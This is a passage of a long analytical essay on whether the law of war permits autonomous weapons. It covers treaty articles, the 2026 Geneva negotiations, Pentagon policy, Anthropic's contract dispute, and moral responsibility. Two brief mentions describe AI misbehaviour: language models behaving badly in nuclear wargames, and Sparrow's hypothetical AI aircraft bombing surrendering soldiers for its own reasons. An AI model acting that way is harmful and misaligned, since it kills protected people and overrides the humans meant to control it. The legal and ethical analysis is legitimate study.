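The negotiators argued about its wording in the 1970s, but their concern was which ranks would bear the duties. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor, recounts the dispute in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). The Swiss delegation complained that the words could burden junior soldiers with duties that belonged to their superiors, and Austria, Sweden and others agreed. Most delegations nevertheless wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. The negotiators evidently assumed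 that people would plan and decide on attacks, but that doesn't show they meant to require it.

Most states have joined the Protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, so for them the rules come from custom, meaning practices that states follow because they believe the law obliges them to. The ICRC matches the main parts of Article 57 to rules in its study of customary law. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), then both at the US Naval War College, also treat the article as custom in *Out of the Loop*. But a speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) noted that states disagree about the customary rule's exact scope.

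Some lawyers also doubt that customary law includes Article 52's presumption about homes and schools. At Minab, that presumption would have helped only if somebody involved in the strike had doubted the database entry.

### The argument that only the result matters

In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said that "there is nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system", though he accepted that human control can help an army obey the law. Jensen, who quotes him, goes through Article 57 clause by clause and concludes that it prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out. He would hold autonomous weapons to the "best application possible" of the law, which might one day be better than any human could manage.

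Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, reached a similar position for different reasons in a 2014 article. He argued that the law of war addresses only human beings, and that a robot, however sophisticated, is something they use. In his view, the people who design, program and deploy it must make sure that the law is respected, but whether they can is an open technical question.

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the law calls for subjective judgements that machines will not be able to make in the foreseeable future, but they argue that people can make these judgements in advance. Somebody sets the limits within which the weapon may attack, and a commander then decides whether those limits suit a particular battlefield. The software only checks whether it has reached the limits. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer the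 weapon operates after a person last adjusted it.

Air forces already divide the work of an attack among several people. Jensen borrows an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs an enemy position through cloud. A targeting team that includes a lawyer has approved the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. The pilot neither sees the target nor carries out a legal analysis. If the attack is lawful, the law can't require the person who releases a weapon to judge everything afresh. However, the targeting team did examine that particular target, which nobody does when a loitering munition finds its own.

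Even if only results matter, the law can forbid a particular use of an autonomous weapon. Article 57 requires attackers to choose the means that will do civilians the least harm, as far as feasible. Suppose a piloted drone would kill fewer bystanders than an autonomous one, with the same chance of success and no significant danger to the pilot. Schmitt and Thurnher say using the autonomous drone would be unlawful. By the same reasoning, if the autonomous drone would kill fewer bystanders, the law could require the attacker to use it.

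### The argument for human judgement

Human Rights Watch put the opposing case in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which argued that nobody could program a robot to duplicate "the psychological processes in human judgment that are necessary to assess proportionality". Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer who works with Human Rights Watch, makes a similar point in the International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons*. She says commanders do more than calculate, because they apply judgement "informed by legal and moral norms and personal experience".

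This is largely a claim about what machines can do, so it might not hold for a better machine. *Beyond the Ban* calls the two camps "techno-pessimists" and "techno-optimists", which fits this part of the debate but not the ICRC's position. In a 2019 paper, the ICRC argued that the rules require judgements by "those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks", and that AI systems must let combatants make those judgements. Under that reading, a machine that left people no room to judge would be unlawful even if it chose its targets perfectly. But the words "carry out" do not appear in Article 57(2)(a), and including them makes it easier to argue for a human at the trigger.

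In a 2012 article, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that the law of war, like the right to due process, presupposes humans who interpret the rules and weigh the facts, so an automatic process cannot take their place. By extension, a program that predicted every verdict correctly would still not give a defendant a trial.

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, suggests that the law's terms are so vague because vagueness leaves room for context and expert judgement and lets others challenge a commander's decision later. In his view, this vagueness also makes it almost impossible to give software the precise labels it needs.

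### Can people use a machine to obey a rule addressed to them?

It depends on whether the rule specifies who must do the task. A driver can use cruise control to keep to the speed limit, but a juror who must weigh the evidence can't hand that task to a computer, even a very accurate one.

The bans on attacking civilians, like a speed limit, require a result without specifying how to achieve it. A civilian who survives because a machine recognised her has received all the protection that Article 51 requires. Article 41 protects people who surrender in much the same way, since it covers anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as having given up. An army therefore can't excuse itself by using a sensor that fails to detect raised hands, though it may use a machine that detects them well. The duty to verify targets also leaves the method open. Schmitt and Thurnher think that attackers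 must make full use of any sensors that would improve identification.

The duty not to launch a disproportionate attack is closer to the juror's duty. It applies to people's decisions, so a person has to form an expectation about civilian harm before launching the weapon. The United States largely accepts this, since it tells commanders to estimate that harm. The main disagreement is over how many such judgements the law requires.

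Suppose a weapon can strike twenty vehicles over five hours. If the whole launch counts as one attack, the commander can make one judgement about all the expected harm. But if each strike is a separate attack, Article 57(2)(a) seems to require a judgement from whoever decided on that strike, and no person decided on any strike individually. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits both readings. A barrage of twenty shells also involves many acts of violence, yet an artillery officer can plan it as a single attack.

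Article 51 prohibits an attacker bombarding a town from treating several clearly separate military objectives as one. By analogy, a commander should not be able to send a weapon across a town to find and strike vehicles and treat the strikes as a single attack. One judgement is much easier to accept for a column of tanks in an empty desert.

The duty to cancel an attack raises a similar difficulty. It applies when a mistake "becomes apparent", but the text does not specify to whom. If no person is watching, a commander might claim that nothing became apparent, and so benefit legally from knowing less. Article 57's general duty of "constant care" counts against that reading. Jensen interprets the duty to cancel as requiring autonomous weapons to be designed so that they can stop an attack if their own sensors or outside information show a problem. But the law has never forbidden weapons that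 nobody can recall after launch, such as artillery shells, although a shell usually lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for the facts to change.

The text therefore supports requiring people to decide whether to launch a weapon based on a genuine estimate of what it will do, but gives little support for requiring them to approve every strike. The ICRC has urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty in 2027, with new limits on autonomous weapons. Its request is weak evidence that existing law lacks those limits, though states sometimes write a treaty to clarify an existing rule.

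### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge proportionality by the standard of the reasonable commander. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, using the available information sensibly, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test concerns what the attacker expected, not what happened. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unforeseeably causes fifteen. The attack is lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive.

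The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, quoted by Jensen, argues that this standard developed around commanders but is not inherently tied to them. A court could ask whether a reasonable commander might have made the same choice as the machine. This would work to some extent, because the standard applies to the decision and doesn't require any particular mental process.

Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that humans might decide in advance how many civilian deaths destroying a certain target could justify, and program the weapon not to attack if it estimated that more would die. They think that one civilian death per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. More advanced software might raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, which poses a greater threat, or adjust it according to whether a tank is heading towards the front.

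A fixed limit on civilian deaths is difficult to set because the military advantage of an attack depends on the rest of the war. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat. Suppose a commander allows one civilian death per tank, and a weapon finds ten tanks with one civilian beside each. After it has destroyed six, the enemy brigade begins to retreat. The last four tanks matter much less, but the weapon may still kill four more civilians while staying within its limit. A commander could reduce this risk by capping total deaths or sending the weapon an update. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a fixed limit must be very conservative, and that a commander should not use the weapon if even that limit is too high.

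A person still makes the moral and legal trade-off in this scheme, by choosing the number. If the machine chose the number, the commander would need a reason to trust its choice. Test results could not provide one, because people disagree about which attacks are excessive, so it is hard to see how the commander could reasonably rely on it. This seems a stronger argument for human judgement than the wording of Article 57.

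### Dignity, conscience and the right to life

Some arguments against autonomous weapons would apply even to a weapon that struck only lawful targets. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a human being should decide whether to use lethal force and bear the weight of each death. A machine cannot understand what it means to die, and nobody can appeal to its mercy. He believed that letting a machine decide would treat the people it killed as objects and violate their dignity. Seixas-Nunes recounts in *The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the report called on states to adopt national moratoria until they agreed on rules.

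One objection is that ordinary weapons often kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench at night does not deliberate about each soldier in it. If Lavender's critics are right, an officer who spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male also showed little respect for the target's dignity. A defender of Heyns can answer that these killings may also violate the victims' dignity, and that one bad practice does not justify another. But the dignity argument would then imply that much lawful warfare is wrong. Civilians might also prefer an accurate machine to a careless human, which counts against the argument.

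Dignity also plays little direct role in the law of targeting. The Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity", but that rule protects people in the enemy's power, such as prisoners. Advocates therefore usually connect dignity to a broader principle.

The Martens Clause may be one basis for requiring a human to decide. It is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at a peace conference in 1899, and Article 1 of Additional Protocol I repeats it. In cases that treaties do not cover, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Docherty relies on it, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) suggests that the clause and the core duties of the law of war may together imply "meaningful human control".

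Opponents reply that the clause fills gaps and that there is no gap here, because Articles 48 to 57 apply to attacks with any weapon. That reply is effective against the claim that autonomous weapons are unregulated, but less so on whether a machine may make the choice at all, which those articles do not address. Kurosaki argues that the principle of humanity instead favours autonomous weapons if they spare more civilians.

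Public conscience is difficult to measure. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries, published in 2021, 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons. But in a 2016 study of American opinion, Michael Horowitz found that support rose when people were told that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons. Courts have also not given the clause much force on its own. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with new military technology, but did not use it to declare nuclear weapons unlawful in every case.

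Human rights law is another possible source of such a requirement. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily, even in war. However, the court held in the same 1996 opinion that the law of war determines whether a killing in combat is arbitrary. In battle, applying the right to life therefore mostly means applying the rules on distinction and proportionality. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that states should not develop and use autonomous weapons unless they have established that such use respects the right to life. The committee's interpretation carries weight but does not bind states.

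The right to life imposes more limits of its own outside war. Police may intentionally kill someone only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. A weapon that fires at any man carrying a rifle could not satisfy that rule, because carrying a rifle does not show whether he is about to kill somebody or would surrender if warned. A machine that could assess those facts would overcome part of this objection.

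### How a state reviews a new weapon

Article 36 requires states to check the legality of a weapon before they use it. A typical review might proceed as follows.

1. A state begins to study, develop or buy a new weapon, or significantly modifies an old one.
2. Its lawyers find out what the weapon does and how the army intends to use it. They do not have to consider every possible misuse.
3. They check whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon, as one does for biological weapons.
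4. They check the general rules. The weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, and its users must be able to aim it at a military objective and limit its effects.
5. Engineers provide test results, and the lawyers decide whether these are good enough for the intended use.
6. The lawyers approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with restrictions, such as use only at sea.

Reviewers have to distinguish an unlawful weapon from a lawful one that somebody might misuse. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, uses the example of a rifle, which is lawful even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it. Schmitt and Thurnher apply this distinction to an autonomous weapon designed to attack people. If the weapon is intended for use in cities, it must be able to tell fighters from civilians, or it is unlawful in itself. If it is intended for use only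 where there are no civilians, it may be lawful without that ability. But its users must be able to confine it to that area, and arguably to a limited time, because civilians may enter the area later.

The fifth step can turn a technical unknown into a legal problem. Article 36 requires a state "to determine" whether the weapon's use would be unlawful. If nobody knows how often a weapon mistakes tractors for tanks, the lawyers can't properly make that determination for farmland. The state then has to gather more evidence, restrict the weapon to places where that error rate matters less, or give it up. If the lawyers approved the radar munition only for small searches, for example, they would need far fewer trials.

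Weapons that learn make legal review harder. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that any significant modification requires a new review, and Jensen expects follow-up reviews for weapons that change on the battlefield. If the software updates itself every night, lawyers must either review every update or decide in advance which changes are too small to require one.

The review also has to cover more than it used to. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, reviewers generally leave proportionality out because it depends on the circumstances of each attack. That makes sense for a rifle, but if software will apply a limit on civilian deaths, somebody has to check beforehand that it applies the limit correctly. Jensen therefore wants reviews to cover the weapon's ability to apply the proportionality rule.

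Article 36 is a fairly weak safeguard, however. It sets no acceptable error rate and does not require states to publish their reviews or let outsiders check them. Jensen acknowledges that states do not always carry out these reviews. Schmitt and Thurnher believe that customary law requires even states outside the Protocol to review new weapons but may not require them to review new tactics. Software like Maven may fall between these categories, since it recommends targets but does not attack them. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues call for reviews adapted to both autonomous weapons and other AI-enabled systems.

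### Which arguments would a flawless machine answer?

If a weapon never struck a person or object that the law protects, and its users had good evidence of this, objections based on distinction would disappear, along with most of those based on precautions. The Article 36 review would become much easier, because the lawyers would have the evidence they now lack. The right to life would add few objections in war, since the killings would comply with the law of war.

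Article 57 would still require people to plan or decide on an attack, but a commander who launched the weapon with a sound estimate of its effects could meet that requirement. Asaro's argument and the ICRC's reading would go further and rule out a weapon that left people no judgement to make. Both would apply even if the weapon performed perfectly, though the treaty's wording only partly supports them.

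Heyns's argument from dignity would still hold in full, because it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. Under the Martens Clause, the principles of humanity might support using the machine if it saved lives, but its use could still violate the dictates of public conscience.

The test is hard to apply to proportionality because people disagree about what a flawless answer would be. Unless states agreed on a measure, a commander would still have to choose how much civilian harm to accept.

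## What limits have governments and developers set beyond the existing law of war?

The law of war lets armies use autonomous weapons in many circumstances, and governments have argued for more than a decade about whether to add further limits. Most of this debate takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members can add protocols that each restrict one kind of weapon, as they did for blinding lasers. In 2023 they gave a group of governmental experts three years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding.

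The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopted resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which called on the CCW's members to work towards completing the group's elements "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution does not bind states and sets no deadline for a treaty.

The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The official date is 4 September because the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice for extending talks without changing the date. The report is non-binding but could lead to treaty negotiations, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

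### Which weapons the text covers

The GGE on LAWS's working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The description still applied if an operator set the target's parameters in advance or used the system only to damage objects.

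On the last day, the chair put on record how the group understood the final version of this paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals to use those tests but had not adopted them. A drone that a pilot normally flies would therefore count if it also had an autonomous attack mode, as it would under the Pentagon's definition.

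The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which limits what the description covers. It means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack choose themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the system is still an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction.

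The description is broad enough that a ship's Phalanx gun would seem to fit it. States may have found it easier to agree on because few consequences follow from it so far. The draft left room to exclude certain types of system later, and Türkiye's delegate stressed that the final paragraph was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. States with guns like the Phalanx would care much more about the wording if a binding ban depended on it.

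### Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit

The December draft contained two main bans on use. One covered weapons that are unlawful by nature, such as those nobody can aim at a military target. The other covered any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use".

Users may be able to limit a weapon's effects without being able to anticipate them, or the reverse. If a weapon retrains itself every night on the data it collected that day, its users may be able to confine it to one valley but have little idea what it will attack there. The commander who sends the radar munition on its wide search, with the error rates assumed earlier, can anticipate the result quite well, since a wrongful strike is almost certain if the munition finds no real target first. But that commander can limit the harm only by shrinking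 the search. The same munition could be permitted on the small search, because the ban applies to particular uses of a weapon rather than to the model.

This legal limit depends partly on technical facts. The ban would rarely stop people from using a machine that made no mistakes if they had good evidence of that, because they could anticipate what it would hit. The words "as required by IHL" also make it unclear how much the ban adds to existing law. An optimist can read it as a new rule for weapons whose behaviour nobody understands, but a sceptical government can say that it only repeats the rule against indiscriminate attacks.

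Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate listed the paragraphs that contained the word "must" and said that they reflected existing obligations and created no new ones. The delegate added that accepting these paragraphs did not mean recognising them as customary law, which matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. The list included paragraphs 31 and 32. Counting from the start of the draft, these are the paragraphs that contain its two bans, so both bans appear to have survived in some form.

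### "Must", "should" and nothing

Diplomats argued over whether to write "must" or "should" because "must" suggests a duty rather than advice. Even "must" creates no duty in a non-binding text, but it gives the next negotiators a stronger starting point. The table compares the December draft with what Türkiye's statement, the chair's later summary and accounts of the cuts show of the 4 September text.

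| Subject | December 2025 draft | Text of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons unlawful by nature | "prohibited" | apparently "must" |
| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | "prohibited" | apparently "must" |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | "shall refrain" | no such paragraph |
| Use only in accordance with IHL | "may only" | apparently "must" |
| Human judgement and control | "is needed" | a requirement, in the chair's words |
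| Measures of control, such as limits on area and time | "should" | still there in some form, but not on Türkiye's "must" list |
| Legal review of weapons | "should" | "must", within each state's own obligations |
| Design and development | states "must" take the rules into account | no reference |

Türkiye did not claim that its list was complete, so the row on measures of control is the least certain. The row on legal reviews is more surprising because the wording seems to have become stronger. However, a state whose treaties do not require it to review its weapons, or that denies having such a duty, could accept this "must" without changing anything.

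In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because delegates could not agree whether to use "shall" or "should". According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates on 3 September that some of them would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. But "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He suggested that the paragraph might return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text over it.

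The Swiss delegate called the version of 3 September a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against diluting it. On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt that draft or a stronger one, arguing that anything less would undo their progress. States then weakened the draft further, removing its references to ethical considerations and to design and development. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those who insisted on changes. The organisation still judged the final version sufficient to start negotiations, which was a sensible retreat if the alternative was no text at all.

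The negotiators also removed "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" from the text. Some delegations had objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of war. According to the chair's summary, the text still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. But engineers try to measure reliability when they count failures, and the negotiators removed the term when they might have begun to specify what it requires.

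Human Rights Watch adds that states narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL alone, but In den Bosch described control and judgement as serving "international law applicable in armed conflict", wording that the United States had proposed that week and Britain and Canada supported. That wording might cover slightly more than IHL. Either way, governments that wanted human rights law to apply explicitly did not get that.

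### Why the word order mattered

The December draft included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September the chair had proposed "control and human judgment", and Türkiye's delegate used that phrase for the final text. Israel's delegate explained why the word order matters in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). If "human" modifies both nouns, readers may take the phrase to mean that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Israel held that people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it.

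The United States had objected to the older phrase in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, American delegates called it a new term that IHL does not require and opposed joining its parts "in a single package". They preferred to spell out existing duties and the measures that help an army carry them out. Their preference has some merit, since states had agreed on the phrase partly because they understood it differently.

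Other delegates wanted the text to require that people be able to act on their judgement for as long as a weapon operated. Singapore's delegate objected that nobody could do this in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The Phalanx gun raises the same difficulty for any rule that covers all weapons.

The ICRC maintained its middle position that people must control a weapon's effects. It said this means, in practice, ruling out the weapons that are hardest to control and restricting the rest.

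The December draft listed five kinds of restriction, all under "should":

- People operate the weapon within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, including through learning in real time.
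- Users can deactivate the weapon in good time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

These are largely the settings that determine how much a commander has decided before launch, but the draft gives no figure for any of them. A state could limit a weapon to 10,000 square kilometres and 30 days and claim to have followed the advice.

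By the week of the final session, the working text no longer included the limit on the number of engagements. The ICRC and several states asked to restore it. The ICRC also wanted to bring back an older provision restricting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. It pointed out that some of the remaining measures already used the word "can", so they would require an army to be able to limit a weapon's area, for example, but not to do so in a given attack. Bangladesh's delegate feared that this wording would make safeguards optional. Canada's delegate replied, in effect, that the measures were optional because they were neither existing duties nor a list that every state had to complete.

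The text mostly uses its stronger verbs for rules that states can already claim to follow, and its weakest verbs for the parts most likely to add something to the law of war. Consensus texts tend to come out this way when some of the governments writing them want no new rules.

### Two more years in Geneva

The next decision was up to the CCW's Review Conference, which is held every five years and met from 16 to 20 November 2026. The experts had recommended that it endorse their elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

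Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year.

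Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference reached a compromise that gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

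Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to finish one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations.

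Those 163 states could not outvote their opponents in Geneva, because a single objection can block a decision under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September, 70 of the convention's members, more than half, already supported negotiations. Under majority rule, the negotiations would probably have started.

Russia's delegate had opposed further restrictions in September, at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for them, since IHL applies in full to these weapons. He also argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing.

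Frustrated governments could write a treaty outside the current talks, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They could then ban whatever they liked, but the United States, Russia and China, which never joined the mine treaty, would probably stay out of this one too. Russia has already called talks in other forums counterproductive. A majority therefore has to choose between a strong treaty without the main producers and a weaker instrument that might include them. The two-year mandate keeps both options open, and armies continue to buy the weapons in the meantime.

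### What the Pentagon requires of itself

Until states agree on binding limits, the most detailed ones are national. The US directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, bans none of them outright but relies on "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, for most of these weapons, two rounds of senior review.

The Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon before development. For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and a legal review.

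The Pentagon's review limits who may approve a weapon more than what the weapon may do. Three senior officials can approve a weapon that searches for targets on its own if the evidence satisfies them. Most of what they examine would matter less if the weapon made no mistakes. Human judgement would still be required, but because the required level is only "appropriate", the Pentagon can find that the decision to launch involved enough of it.

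The April 2026 targeting doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI but leaves the commander, who may be demanding a thousand targets in a day, to decide how much reliance is too much.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, a period that ended in September. A revision could tighten the review or shorten it. Until the Pentagon publishes a new text, outsiders can judge only the 2023 version. This kind of limit is fragile because an administration can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

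### Anthropic's refusal

Suppliers can set limits too. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic, whose model Claude already ran on classified American networks, wanted to keep two exceptions, barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two exceptions. It objected to mass surveillance mainly because of the harm to people's liberties, and a model that never made mistakes would make the surveillance more effective. It objected to autonomous weapons because it considered current models "simply not reliable enough". The company offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve them, which suggests that it did not think such weapons were wrong in principle.

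The Pentagon based its answer on legal authority. No American law bans fully autonomous weapons, and the department's directive allows them after review. Both sides could be right, because a use may be lawful even if the system is not fit for it. They disagreed about who should decide in such cases.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage American systems. The formal designation followed in March and threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

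Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The first rulings went in different directions:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the government's measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to show that the government had punished it for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. The government appealed.
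- On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. It set the argument for May.

Neither order was a final judgment on the designation, and neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely choose targets.

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters choose a president, Congress makes the law, and officers answer to both, but nobody elected Anthropic. If each supplier could add its own rules of war, an army would have to track dozens of private policies, and a company might withdraw a tool during a campaign because it disliked an operation. A commander under attack also cannot wait for a supplier's lawyers. On this view, a company that thinks the law is too permissive should try to persuade Congress to change it.

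The best argument for Anthropic is that its engineers have seen how the model fails, and much of that evidence never reaches the buyer. Makers of other dangerous products refuse to sell them for uses they consider unsafe, and few people think this usurps the government's authority. The law has no rule here partly because legislators have not caught up with the technology, so the lack of a rule does not prove that they approve. The Pentagon would also be judging its own case, since it both wants the weapon and writes the policy that permits it.

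These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The government's right to decide what its army does is compatible with a company's right to decide what it sells. If they cannot agree, the obvious remedy is to end the contract, and Judge Lin noted that the department could have stopped using Claude. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to depend on a supplier with such terms, but a much weaker reason for a designation that threatens the supplier's other customers.

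But Anthropic's refusal is a poor substitute for law. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The published contract wording allows all lawful purposes but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive requires "appropriate" judgement, not a person's approval of each strike, so it is hard to tell how much that clause forbids. A company's limit also depends on its own assessment of its models. Anthropic could decide next year, without a public vote, that its models were reliable enough, and its stated reason for refusing would then disappear.

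### A limit that does not depend on the technology

Some governments have accepted that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, without waiting for evidence about how autonomous systems perform. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this principle in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The leaders' statement would apply even to a model that never made mistakes, although language models have behaved badly enough in nuclear wargames to supply a technical reason for it. The statement resembles the juror's duty more than the driver's because it reserves a choice for people even if a machine might choose better.

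The limit on letting a program start a nuclear war was probably easy to accept. No state gains much from delegating that decision, which may never arise, and leaders have good reason to keep it for themselves. A drone unit, by contrast, chooses targets every day and loses some of them whenever it waits for a person.

The commitment is political, with no treaty or means of inspection. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, did not take part in the Lima statement. The statement covers only the decision itself, leaving open how much of the work before and after that decision a machine may do. A president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack. If software had assessed the radar data and recommended a response, the president would still decide, but under much the same conditions as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

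## Is anyone morally responsible when an autonomous system kills wrongly?

Any limit on an autonomous weapon can fail, and the weapon may then kill someone wrongly. Moral blame for that death is a separate matter from criminal liability. Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody would deserve blame, and that this is reason enough not to use the weapon.

### Machines that learn

In 2004, Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He starts with ordinary devices. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, that person is responsible, because everyone knows what a lit candle can do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual, or common knowledge in the case of candles, tells users what a device will do and so gives them control over it. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

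1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so its makers cannot predict everything it will do, and no manual can tell its users.
3. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that people lack.
4. Some of the harm it does is therefore harm that neither its makers nor its users controlled well enough to deserve blame.

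Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not program this behaviour and could not have predicted it. The manufacturer also could not remove all such errors, because the lift learns by trial and error and has to make some mistakes to improve.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people are blameless because a machine's errors are unpredictable. Matthias accepts that people can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, for example that 97% of lifts will run close to their best. But he says that nobody can be certain from such a figure how a particular lift will behave, so it does not help to assign responsibility. That conclusion seems wrong when harm is likely enough. The commander who sent the radar munition on its wide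 search could not know which van it might hit, but a wrongful strike was over 99% likely if the munition found no real target first. Most people would blame that commander for the baker's death.

The argument also applies less to a weapon whose developers freeze its software before launch, although Matthias points out that tests are the only way to find out what a trained neural network will do.

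### Sparrow's three suspects

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should try for a war crime that a machine commits. In his example, an aircraft run by sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine identifies the soldiers correctly, understands the situation and has reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome or that the attack will frighten other soldiers.

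Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies "like vermin", and grieving relatives cannot learn who killed their loved ones and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he thinks it is unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. He considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be responsible.

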